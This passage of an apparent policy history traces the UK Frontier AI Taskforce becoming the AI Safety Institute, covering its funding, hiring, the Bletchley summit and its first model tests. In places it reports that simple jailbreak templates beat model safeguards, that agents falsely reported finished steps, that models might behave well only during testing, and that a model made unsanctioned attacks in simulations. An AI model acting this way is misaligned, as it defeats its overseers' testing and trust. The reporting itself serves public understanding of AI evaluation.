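The Taskforce's spending is much harder to establish. The summary of expenditure in DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) has no line for it. DSIT's budget memorandum puts the other departments' contributions to the institute under support for the digital, broadcasting and media sectors, so that heading probably includes at least some of the Taskforce's costs. It also covers much larger programmes, and the department spent £226.7 million under it in 2023–24, out of a total of £13.1 billion.

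The summit, the only related item with an exact price, cost DSIT £27.7 million in 2023–24, according to the department's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. DSIT did not say whether this came out of the £100 million. If it did, the summit used more than a quarter of the fund, and the Taskforce had much less than £100 million for research.

It is also unclear what happened to the part of the money that ministers first intended for public services. Writing for the trade association techUK, Buckley (2024) said in *The AI Safety Institute’s Ambitions and Progress Reports* that the new institute would continue the Taskforce's research and evaluations, while DSIT kept the job of finding uses for AI in the public sector. Some of the £100 million may have stayed with DSIT to fund that work.

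Even with these gaps, a rough calculation shows that the Taskforce could afford to pay researchers government salaries. The New York Times reported that by 2026 most of the institute's staff could earn up to £145,000 a year. Thirty researchers on that salary would cost about £4.4 million a year before pensions and employer's taxes, and the Taskforce had far fewer than thirty in the summer of 2023. Hogarth's difficulty was that the people he wanted could earn far more elsewhere.

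### Recruiting the researchers

In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, on 30 October, Hogarth wrote that persuading leading researchers to join had been his hardest challenge. He thought the prestige of the leading AI companies and the chance to learn there were as much of an obstacle as the pay. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote. The mission was to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

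His first senior researcher was Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford. Gal became research director and remained an associate professor at the university. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before the summit. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* (2023) called his role consultative. Other team members had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, or the American research groups Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

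Two more well-known people had joined the Taskforce by the end of October. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had worked on the regulation and governance of advanced AI and on safety procedures for the company's future systems. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, was to work on evaluating AI's effects on society. She had led an ethics team at Twitter and helped run a public event that summer at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, where visitors tried to make AI models produce unwanted output.

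The Taskforce advertised on LinkedIn and took expressions of interest through an online form, and personal contacts seem to have helped. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth wrote that researchers there had been telling people they knew to join and speaking up for the Taskforce to the heads of AI companies.

This recruitment gives the structural account some support. Oxford, Cambridge and DeepMind were all within about sixty miles of Hogarth's office, and Sunak could not have created any of them in a summer. However, the three American groups and OpenAI are in California, so the US government had those people in its own country, and Britain still hired some of them first. Nearby talent clearly made recruitment easier, but somebody also had to approach these people and offer them something interesting.

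Several of the best-known recruits could join without giving up their existing careers. Gal stayed at Oxford. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang were seconded, or lent, by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit which they founded and which designs ways of governing new technology. Such arrangements are quick to set up and require less commitment from recruits, but the government may lose their expertise once the loan ends.

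### Pay allowances and hiring exemptions

The institute later paid more than civil service grades allow by adding a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary. An undated advertisement, Jobsgopublic's *Cyber Security Researcher*, lists three levels. At the lowest, an allowance of between £42,505 and £52,505 at least doubled the base salary of £42,495. At the highest, the two together came to as much as £135,000. The first recruits of 2023 may have had different terms, since the advertisement was for the later institute. Even these packages were small next to what some staff gave up, which The New York Times put at millions of dollars.

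The hiring rules were another obstacle. British law normally requires civil servants to be hired through fair and open competition, and the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this. It can allow exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying.

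DSIT argued that the team's work was urgent and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The Commission responded by trialling "Class Approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people to certain kinds of role without open competition. The institute had to give them technical and behavioural interviews first, and to report regularly on how it used the approvals. Once the Commission was satisfied with the results, it allowed DSIT more exceptions, and it has since offered the same method to other organisations. It publishes the exceptions it grants for senior posts.

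These exemptions came too late to explain the Taskforce's fast start. The Civil Service Commission describes a request from 2024, by which time the Taskforce had already become the institute, so Hogarth had to manage without class approvals in the summer of 2023. The exemptions are better evidence of how the institute kept growing afterwards. The Commission is independent of ministers, so Sunak could not have ordered it to agree. Officials had to make a case, accept conditions and show that they were keeping to them. By then the institute was getting some of what it needed through ordinary negotiation with other public bodies, which should have made it more likely to survive a change of prime minister.

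### The advisory board and the partners

In September Hogarth announced seven members of an advisory board. Two were prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Christiano had run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models do what people intend. Three came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Matt Clifford was vice chair. The last member was Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Hogarth wanted her view of how AI was affecting medicine.

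Testing whether a model gives dangerous help with a weapon or a cyberattack requires knowing what real attackers find difficult, and much of that knowledge is secret. GCHQ had been gathering it for decades, so the security officials could offer the Taskforce expertise that AI companies mostly lack. This was the kind of structural advantage that the third explanation relies on, but no unit in government had needed it for testing frontier AI before 2023. Keast-Butler's seat on the board connected GCHQ to the Taskforce, though that alone does not show how much information they shared.

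The board had no member from a trade union or a consumer group. In the week Hogarth announced the board, the Trades Union Congress started its own AI taskforce to press for new laws protecting workers, according to Computer Weekly.

Hogarth also made up for his small staff by working with outside organisations. By 30 October the Taskforce had 11 partners. ARC Evals was to help assess risks just beyond what current models could do. The cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits worked on hacking. Heidy Khlaaf, who ran that work, had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. Apollo Research looked at how people might lose control of AI systems, including through models that behave well only during testing. OpenMined was building software to let researchers in different organisations share access to data and models. The others were Advai, the Center for AI Safety, the Collective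 Intelligence Project, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, RAND and Redwood Research.

Relying on partners was sensible for a unit with a deadline in November. A specialist firm could start within weeks, whereas the Taskforce would have needed months to hire and train a similar team. But much of this ability belonged to the partners, and the government would have it only as long as they wanted to help or the money lasted. Most of the partners therefore do not count towards the evaluation capacity that the British state itself had gained by October.

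### From 3 years of experience to 150

Hogarth measured progress in an unusual way. He added up the years that everyone on the research team had spent working on frontier AI and published the total in both progress reports.

The starting figure was a single person. Nitarshan Rajkumar had three years of experience, and according to Hogarth he had paused his PhD to join DSIT in April, after Donelan recruited him. (UKTN's report that he had advised the department and its predecessor for two years by 2024 implies an earlier start.)

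| Date | Total experience | Growth since the previous figure | Years added per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | | |
| 7 September 2023 | Over 50 years | About 17-fold in 11 weeks | About 4 |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 years | 3-fold in 7 weeks | About 14 |

The team's total experience grew fifty-fold over the 18 weeks. It doubled about every 2.7 weeks up to September and about every 4.4 weeks after that. Growth therefore slowed in percentage terms, but the team added more than three times as many years of experience per week in the second period. Hogarth understated the increase when he wrote in September that he had raised the total "by an order-of-magnitude", since a tenfold increase would have brought it to only 30 years.

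The percentages are so large mainly because the starting point was so low. If Rajkumar's first two colleagues had brought ten years of experience each, the total would have risen almost eightfold with a team of only three. The number of researchers is easier to interpret. DSIT told Parliament that the Taskforce had 14. The answer is undated on Parallel Parliament, but it uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce, so it must come from the autumn of 2023.

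The later total is hard to reconcile with a team of 14. If the 14 were the early September team, with a little over 50 years of experience between them, they averaged about 3.6 years each, close to Rajkumar's three. If they were the late October team, they averaged almost 11 years each, which is longer than frontier language models had existed. Donelan herself told MPs that December that four years earlier such models could "barely string a coherent sentence together". An average of 11 years would have to include a lot of research on older kinds of AI.

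The most likely explanation for the total of 150 years by 30 October is that the Taskforce had recruited more senior people and counted their experience generously. Growth in the team probably doesn't explain it alone. At 3.6 years each, reaching 150 years would have taken about 42 people, and the AI Safety Institute reported a technical team of only a little over 30 the following May. Hogarth did not explain what qualified as frontier research, or whether the total included all the experience of anyone who worked for the Taskforce one day a week.

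Even a perfect count would be a poor measure of whether the Taskforce could test a model well. Someone may have spent ten years inventing better training methods without ever designing an evaluation. A biologist who knows where most amateurs fail when making a pathogen would add nothing to the total, though a test for biological weapons might depend on her. The count also leaves out most of what else testers need, such as computing power and access to the models. The number of models tested, the flaws found and the changes companies made as a result would be better measures, but in October 2023 the Taskforce had hardly had time to produce any of them.

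In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said of AI that there was "no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth quoted this in his first report and set out to prove that capable people would work for a government if someone asked them properly. The years of experience he reported are convincing evidence for that narrower claim, whichever way he counted them.

The new researchers were also a small part of DSIT's work on AI. By December, about 120 of the department's little over 2,000 staff were in teams that worked only on AI, Munby told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Most of the 120 were presumably policy officials.

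### Computing power

Hogarth wanted his researchers to have the same resources they would have had at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. At first they used computers arranged with 10DS, the data science team at 10 Downing Street. They needed these for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on chosen examples) and for interpretability research (trying to work out what is happening inside a model). The Taskforce again benefited from being close to the prime minister, since it could borrow from his office while it waited for more computing power.

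The bigger machine was Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with thousands of GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI models. The Taskforce helped DSIT and the university start it as the first part of a national AI Research Resource for scientists outside the large companies. The money came from a separate programme of around £900 million, which also included an even larger supercomputer that the government planned for Edinburgh.

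In October Hogarth wrote that these investments "fundamentally change" the projects his researchers could take on, but the Taskforce had no supercomputer of its own before it was renamed. In December Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Bristol machine would start work the following summer and that a smaller facility in Cambridge would open within weeks.

For models whose weights the companies kept secret, the Taskforce depended on the early access the companies had promised in June, which more chips could not replace. At the end of October, Hogarth was still saying that he was working to secure that access.

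### Hogarth's investments and other conflicts of interest

The Taskforce expected to test models from Anthropic, one of the companies Hogarth had backed. Without safeguards, he could have made money from a favourable finding or from learning about a model before the public did.

The sale of Hogarth's holdings, which the government announced in June, also covered companies that make safety tools for foundation models. It was one of several measures that would apply from the start of his role, and the government promised regular checks as the Taskforce's work changed. Hogarth was also a founder of Plural, a venture capital fund, and the government did not explain in the announcement how the measures would apply to the fund's investments.

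Munby told MPs in December that officials had first defined the scope of the Taskforce, and that Hogarth then had to sell every holding that fell within it. Munby had gone through "every single line of his portfolio" with him. He would receive only what each holding had been worth on the day of his appointment, so he could not gain from a rise in its value while he was chair. He also worked unpaid. DSIT had set up a small team to run similar checks on other recruits quickly, with stricter conditions for people who had more influence over policy.

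Fixing the price was a good and necessary safeguard, because it removed most of Hogarth's financial interest even before a sale went through. Six months after Hogarth had started work, Munby said the sales "will take place", so at least some were still incomplete when the Taskforce became the institute.

Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion, 225 times as much. Hogarth's stake would have grown less, because companies usually issue new shares when they raise money. He told the newspaper that selling the stake had not been a trivial decision for someone with a mortgage.

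The public could not check any of this at the time. Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP on the committee, asked whether DSIT would publish the interests of the institute's leaders. Munby said it would do no more than was normal for civil servants and public appointments. Munby argued that running updates on large stakes in private companies could move the market, but said the department might give more details once the sales were complete. Long Bailey replied that MPs would have to take her word for it. Munby said, "That is ultimately how the conflicts of interest process in Government usually works." Her concern about the market is a reasonable argument for waiting, but a weak one against publishing a list after the last sale.

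Selling shares also could not remove other ties. Gal still had his Oxford group and Chowdhury still ran Humane Intelligence. Christiano had founded the research centre that ARC Evals belonged to, and he sat on the advisory board while the Taskforce was working with ARC Evals. Donelan's defence was that the field was tiny. She told the committee that people said everyone who truly understood frontier AI would fit into one train carriage, and that anyone with no ties to the industry would probably have "nothing to do with AI".

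## The Bletchley Park summit and the first model tests, 2023–2024

World leaders and AI executives met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked in the Second World War. By then the Taskforce had hired its first researchers, but it had not agreed with the companies how it would examine their unreleased models. The summit gave the Taskforce a deadline for hiring and for reaching that agreement.

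### Sunak's case for testing before legislating

A week before the summit, in a speech at the Royal Society, Sunak explained why the state should test AI models itself. He argued that only the developers were testing them, that even they did not always know what their models might become capable of, and that competition gave them reasons to hurry. He did not want them "marking their own homework", an image he used again in a 2026 interview with The New York Times. He also thought only governments could properly assess risks to national security. That is probably his best argument, since a company can hire biologists and hackers but has no right to see secret intelligence about what terrorists have tried.

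Sunak used the same lack of knowledge as a reason not to legislate yet, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something people did not fully understand. Answering questions afterwards, he added that encouraging innovation had historically been the right approach for Britain, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. The same day, in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called Sunak's view of how little people understood AI "overly bleak" and pointed to existing research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks.

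Mittelstadt's objection seems right for the kinds of AI that banks and public bodies had used for years. Frontier models were newer and less well understood, but even for them Sunak's argument counts against only some laws. Rules on how safe a model must be would have needed knowledge that nobody had in 2023. Parliament could still have required companies to show the government their models before release, and the tests would have helped to supply that knowledge.

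MPs had asked for a narrow AI bill, but the government left it out of the legislative programme it announced on 7 November. The next day Emran Mian, the DSIT official in charge of digital technologies, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that ministers had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. He also said "the gap has been on the safety side" and that the government was filling it by building technical capability. The Institute for Government (2023), a think tank, had already contrasted Sunak's activity abroad on future risks with his light-touch approach at home.

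### Working to a date

Mian told the committee that the summit had been "an important test" for the Taskforce, which wanted to have early findings ready by then. Its researchers opened the roundtables with presentations on subjects such as misuse and whether AI agents could escape their users' control. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice when the user's messages suggested they were working class. Mian admitted that much of this work had not been peer reviewed. The work showed that a team a few months old could produce findings to discuss, but not that it could test models reliably.

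The deadline probably sped up hiring too. Hogarth's count of the team's experience had been rising by about 14 years a week just before the summit. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported that it rose only from 150 to 168 years between November and January, fewer than two a week. Part of the slowdown came from departures. David Krueger went back to academic work, and Rumman Chowdhury gave up the research director's post that Hogarth had announced in October. Another possible reason is that the people who were easiest to persuade had joined first.

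Ministers also used the summit date to put pressure on the companies. According to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers urged the companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. The prospect of meeting heads of government gave the companies a reason to do so.

### The Bletchley Declaration and the science report

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Declaration on the first day, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia among the signatories. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. Their main concerns were cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation and models that do not follow human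 intentions.

The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks and to develop their own policies, including tools for safety testing and "relevant public sector capability". They accepted that these policies might differ. Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in the preparations, told MPs that the Declaration was a communiqué that created no formal obligations.

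The Bletchley Declaration was still a large change in what governments would put in writing. The British white paper had barely mentioned existential risk seven months earlier, and now China and the United States had both signed a text about catastrophic harm from AI. Clifford said that even the definition of frontier AI had been contentious when preparations began.

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a "State of the Science" report, as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records. The idea came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. Yoshua Bengio would chair the work, countries would nominate experts, and the report would review existing research without recommending policies. Aaron Bell, an MP on the committee, worried that a report that 28 countries had to agree on would be out of date by the time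 it appeared. Clifford replied that this was why the next summit, in South Korea, would follow in six months instead of a year.

The interim version came out in May 2024 and involved representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The British institute provided the secretariat for both this version and the planned final one. Other governments therefore relied on the institute's work, which gave a future British minister one more reason to keep the institute.

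### What the companies agreed to

On the second day, Sunak chaired a smaller meeting on testing. Ten countries and the EU took part, along with nine companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China did not attend, although its minister joined a parallel session on the science report. Clifford denied any disagreement. He said the organisers had always planned to discuss such intrusive testing only among countries with long-standing security ties, and that Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets.

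Clifford called the result a "landmark agreement". He told MPs that under it, the companies would work with governments to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. The UK government presented it in a press release as a move away from leaving safety solely to the companies.

The text itself is weaker. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the companies and governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and acknowledged that testing should happen before and after release. The statement does not commit any company to hand over a particular model or set a date by which testers would receive one. Clifford conceded to the committee that it was not a law and that, in theory, the parties could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

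The statement could also have worked against Britain, because in it governments recognised a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models "developed within their countries". Most of the nine companies were American, so read literally, it left most of this work to the United States. The participants added that countries where the models are deployed kept their own responsibilities. Britain had arranged the meeting and had the larger team, but its claim to test American models still depended on the companies finding the arrangement useful.

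### From Taskforce to institute

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in a speech on 26 October, before the summit, and launched it at the summit's end, a day after Vice-President Kamala Harris had spoken in London about the planned American institute. Hogarth later described the permanent institute as a result of the summit. The summit's success cannot have been the reason for creating it, since the announcement came first, but the approaching summit may well have been, because a host benefits from having something to announce.

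According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth stayed as chair and the advisory board moved to the institute with him. The institute would have priority access to the new supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge, and it began with agreements to work with the American institute and the government of Singapore. Its first task was to prepare tests for the models companies were expected to release in 2024.

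In the institute's founding paper, the UK government gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would evaluate models, do wider safety research and share information with governments, companies and the public. DSIT kept the Taskforce's original work on adoption and British capabilities, as Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023). This split completed the change of purpose that had begun in June.

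Mian also explained the funding to MPs more clearly than ministers had. He said the £100 million covered that financial year and the next, and that the government had promised to continue "that funding level" to the end of the decade. That is about £50 million a year. Araujo and colleagues understood that the £100 million had to last until 2030, which would mean far less each year. Mian's account deserves more weight because he was the responsible official and was speaking to Parliament. However, the promise for later years depended on budgets that future ministers would set.

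Calling the institute "permanent" also requires caution, because no Act defined its duties or protected its existence. Ministers created it by announcement and described it in a paper to Parliament, which allowed them to launch it within days. Another government could change its name, subject or size just as quickly.

### Criticism of the summit

*Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth*, a Guardian article that Von Thun co-wrote, agreed with critics who thought the summit's organisers had put large technology companies ahead of civil society and "far-fetched existential risks" ahead of everyday ones. It called for governments to make laws instead of letting the companies lead.

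Mian told the committee that people had "massively oversold" the division between groups worried about present harms and those worried about extinction. The government had published the list of civil society organisations that attended, and he thought they did not all belong to one camp. Officials had also held events with the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK before the summit. Clifford cited the demonstration about social class as proof that the programme had covered bias.

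Clifford responded to the charge that large companies had captured the process by saying that developers of unusually powerful systems should face unusual scrutiny. He said small firms did not have to open their models to government testers, whereas the largest developers had agreed to do so. This is a fair answer to the fear that safety rules would crush small competitors, but not to the complaint about influence, because the large companies had helped negotiate the terms of their own scrutiny.

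The summit did address present harms, but its critics were right about its priorities. Clifford himself said that it had focused in particular on catastrophic risk. The agreement on testing was between governments and companies, and no civil society group was among the named participants. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, contrasted Britain's approach with that of the Biden administration, which was giving federal agencies detailed instructions on AI in policing, immigration and housing. Britain's nearest equivalent for government algorithms was a voluntary reporting standard, under which, he said, public bodies had published six reports in more than a year.

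Gill (2023) assessed the summit for the Institute for Government in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*. He thought the announcements were limited in focus but at "the upper end of plausible outcomes", and that Sunak deserved credit for starting a conversation between governments. He found Sunak's public interview with Elon Musk oddly deferential. He also thought other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's wish to lead, and that British influence might already have peaked. He expected America and Europe to turn voluntary arrangements into regulation, which would leave Britain trying to keep a useful role in the discussions.

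### How Britain negotiated access to the models

On 12 June, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised "early or priority access" to their models. Officials had negotiated that wording with the companies but had not agreed what it meant in practice, TIME reports. They did not know whether they would receive the models' weights, be able to run the models on secure government computers, or only get a link to a model on a company's own machines.

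The government asked the companies for their models' weights. The companies considered this out of the question, because the weights were their most valuable property and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from thieves. If they gave the weights to one government, others would ask too, including undemocratic ones. Relations became strained over the following weeks. Officials then realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and dropped the request. According to TIME, they privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

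Clifford made this sound more like a choice when he spoke to MPs in November. He said Britain was not asking for weights "at this stage" because testers needed the same form of access the public would have. If a company offered only a chatbot, the government should test the chatbot. If customers could fine-tune the model, testers should be able to do so too, and if the company planned to publish the weights, testers should test the full model. His account is compatible with TIME's, since Britain had stopped asking by then, but he did not mention the refusal.

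His principle is reasonable for judging what an ordinary customer could do with a model, but less useful for judging what would happen if someone stole the weights and removed the safeguards, or if a company used a model internally for months before releasing it. Clifford acknowledged that many of the companies would say it did not go far enough.

Officials then had to make sure that the companies could not watch the tests. Some researchers feared that a developer who knew the questions could adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests on their servers, and individual testers would not have to identify themselves. Clifford said this "logging-free access" would also keep the government's questions out of the training of later models.

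In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that can give detailed advice on an advanced experiment with a harmless virus can probably do the same for a dangerous one. The compromise protected both sides' secrets, but it relied on trust, since the tests ran on machines the companies controlled.

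Sunak overstated the government's access to the models. On 26 October he said that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". Two weeks later, Clifford told MPs that officials were still negotiating formal agreements with the three companies, which he called hugely complex because of the commercial, property and security interests at stake. It took at least five months to turn Sunak's one-sentence promise into usable access.

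### Doubts about access in 2024

In February 2024 Hogarth reported that the institute had begun testing models from leading companies before release. The same month, the Financial Times reported on the limits of the voluntary agreements. According to China Daily's account of that story, a government spokesperson replied that testing was under way and that the government would "welcome ongoing access" to the most capable models. Hogarth wrote on LinkedIn that the institute was putting the Bletchley agreement into practice.

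The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May, cited suggestions that some developers had not given the institute their unreleased models. The committee's MPs called this a "major concern" but praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team, Research Professional News reported. They wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused, according to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*. Computer Weekly reported that they also asked which models the institute had tested before release, what it had found and whether developers had changed anything as a result.

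Rowe presents the lack of access as a fact, while the MPs wrote of "suggestions" and added "if true". The evidence points to patchy access rather than none. By May the institute had tested at least one frontier model before its release, a model the chancellor had mentioned in his Budget but not named. The institute had not published a list of the companies that had cooperated, which may have helped keep them friendly but left the government unable to answer its critics with examples.

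The institute's access to models remained uneven after 2024. According to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, which relays a later TIME report, Google DeepMind did not give the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it in March 2025. The company said it had shared the model with the institute, though evidently not in time for a test before release.

### The tests of April 2024

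*Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which the AI Security Institute posted in May 2024 under its earlier name, contains the institute's first detailed results. The testers examined five large language models that the public could already use and identified them only by colour, so readers could not tell which company had made each one.

| Area | What the testers set | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 95 public hacking puzzles, written for school and university students, and 10 private ones | The best models solved more than half of the school puzzles but few of the university ones |
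| Chemistry and biology | More than 600 private questions, which human experts also answered | Most models did about as well as the experts |
| Acting as agents | Software tasks that would take an expert from under an hour to 20 hours | The two best models finished 20–40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones |
| Safeguards | Harmful questions, asked plainly and then with simple tricks | With the tricks, every model tested answered almost every question at least once in five attempts |

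The hacking puzzles were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The testers gave the models tools for writing and running code, and three attempts at each puzzle. They wrote the ten private puzzles because the public ones and their answers might have been in the models' training data. The models did about as well on the private puzzles as on the public ones, so memorized answers probably did not explain their scores.

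The chemistry and biology questions resembled those a scientist or a curious beginner might ask, and the models had to write out their answers instead of choosing from a list. The human experts had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web and had up to an hour for each question. But there were few of them: two for basic biology, three each for advanced chemistry and laboratory automation, and 11 who shared the advanced biology questions. The comparison therefore supports a claim that the models were roughly at expert level, but not a precise ranking.

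An AI model marked most of the answers. It almost never accepted an answer that human markers thought wrong, but its marks often differed from theirs on which answers were partly right. Agreement between the model and the human markers was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the humans, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The testers later improved the AI marker.

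The testers also tried to give the agents good tools, since a capable model can fail without them. On a public benchmark, agents using these tools scored 25%, just ahead of one rival set of tools and behind the leader's 32%. The models began the long tasks with sensible plans but did not check their work enough or correct early mistakes. They sometimes reported finishing steps they had not finished.

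The results on safeguards were the most worrying. One model answered up to 28% of the private harmful questions without any attack. The attacks the testers used were basic, such as placing the question inside a prepared template, and anyone with ordinary access could have used them. The testers also tried the attacks on harmless questions about similar subjects and found no substantial drop in accuracy, so the answers an attacker obtained would probably be useful.

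None of these scores describes current models. By 2025, according to the AI Security Institute, models had begun to complete hacking tasks that normally require ten years of experience. They could also finish hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. In September 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The 2024 tests had lasting value because the government had designed them itself and could compare later models with the results.

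### Inspect and a larger team

The testers ran these evaluations on Inspect, a software library that the institute built and then released for free in May 2024. Inspect provides code for sending tasks to a model, giving it tools and marking its answers, which testers would otherwise have to write themselves. Different teams can use it to run the same test in the same way and compare results. TIME reported in early 2025 that Inspect had become popular with businesses and other governments.

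Inspect also gave the institute influence that did not depend on the companies. Britain could publish a good tool without being granted access, and no company could take it back. Few traditional policy units would have produced such a tool, but the institute had hired people who could write software.

The AI Safety Institute's technical team grew from 23 researchers in February 2024 to over 30 in May, and the institute aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The most notable arrival was Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hogarth recalled a possible recruit telling him in July 2023 that he might hire some good people, but probably never anyone like Irving. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, came to lead research on AI's effects on society. In its fourth progress report, the institute also announced an office in San Francisco, where it could recruit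 Americans and work more closely with its American counterpart.

### Tests before release

By November 2024 the institute had tested 16 models. TIME found that it had examined at least three frontier models before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Anthropic and OpenAI had mentioned the tests in documents they published with their models. The Gemini Ultra test was not publicly known until three people told TIME about it. Two of them said the test had found no significant new risks.

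These three tests are the best evidence that the promise Sunak announced in June 2023 had practical results. All three companies that made the promise let the institute examine at least one important model before release. No other government had such an arrangement when Sunak announced his. But if the three tests TIME reported were the only ones done before release, the institute tested the other 13 models too late for its findings to affect the decision to launch.

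The British and American institutes also jointly tested a version of Claude. It outperformed every other model they had tried on software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research. They found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards, much as the British testers had found with other models in April.

### What Sunak's backing could not secure

The institute had no legal power to demand a model. This was partly Sunak's choice, since he could have asked Parliament for that power. A law would have helped only to a limited extent, because most of the companies were American and could have delayed releasing their models in Britain if they disliked its terms. Labour promised before the 2024 election to regulate the most powerful developers, and that November its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of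 UK AI Safety Bill* reports that a main aim of the bill was to make the voluntary testing agreements binding, but that it was at risk of being pushed aside.

Clifford had given MPs good reason to doubt that companies' goodwill would last. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, when it had no serious competitor. He expected much stronger commercial pressure with the next model, because each month of testing would keep it from customers. Companies might be sincere about safety and still find government tests too slow. Access could also fail for reasons unrelated to their sincerity, as an interruption in 2026 showed.

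Even with more money, the institute could not have certified a model as safe. A tester who finds no dangerous abilities may have asked the wrong questions or used poor tools. Irving told TIME that the science was "not strong enough" to rule out all risks and that, given the institute's access at the time, some of the necessary experiments could take place only inside the companies. Even if a company had offered the weights of a frontier model, the institute would have lacked the equipment and expertise to study them. Irving said the institute would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

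The institute also had no control over what companies did with its findings. In April 2024 it sent each developer the detailed results for its own model. The government said it "would expect" companies to deal with any risks before launch, but no rule required them to. The institute often kept its results and the companies' responses confidential for security and intellectual property reasons, so outsiders could not judge whether its work had made a model safer. It was developing thresholds for dangerous capabilities that might trigger stricter regulation, but ministers would have to decide whether to act on them.

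Publishing more might have put pressure on a careless developer, but it might also have led that developer to withhold its next model from the institute. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

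## The British institute after Sunak, 2024–2026

Rishi Sunak lost the general election of 4 July 2024, and Keir Starmer formed a Labour government the next day. The institute was eight months old. No Act of Parliament protected it, and much of what made it unusual, including its first director and its dealings with AI companies, had come from Sunak. If the institute had depended on him, the damage should have appeared within a year or two as a smaller budget, departing researchers, a changed remit or companies that stopped cooperating.

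The election is an imperfect test. Labour had promised to regulate the most powerful AI developers, so Starmer's ministers had their own reason to keep people who understood frontier models. But by early 2025 many governments preferred to talk about AI's opportunities, which made Starmer's first year fairly hard for a body with "safety" in its name. The prime minister changed again in July 2026, when Andy Burnham, also from Labour, replaced Starmer.

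### The computing projects that Labour withdrew

In August 2024 the new government withdrew £1.3 billion that the Conservatives had promised for computing. About £800 million was for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for expanding the national AI Research Resource. Ministers said their predecessors had announced the projects without setting aside the money.

Neither project was part of the institute's budget, so the withdrawal did not cut the institute's funding. Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine to which the institute had priority access, still opened in July 2025. The withdrawal might have hurt the institute later by leaving its researchers and their university partners with less computing power than they had expected.

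Ministers soon changed their minds, but the scientists lost about a year. In January 2025 ministers promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, and in June they revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. DSIT (2026) put the commitment to the AI Research Resource at £1 billion in its annual report for 2025–26, twice what Labour had withdrawn.

### The institute's own budget

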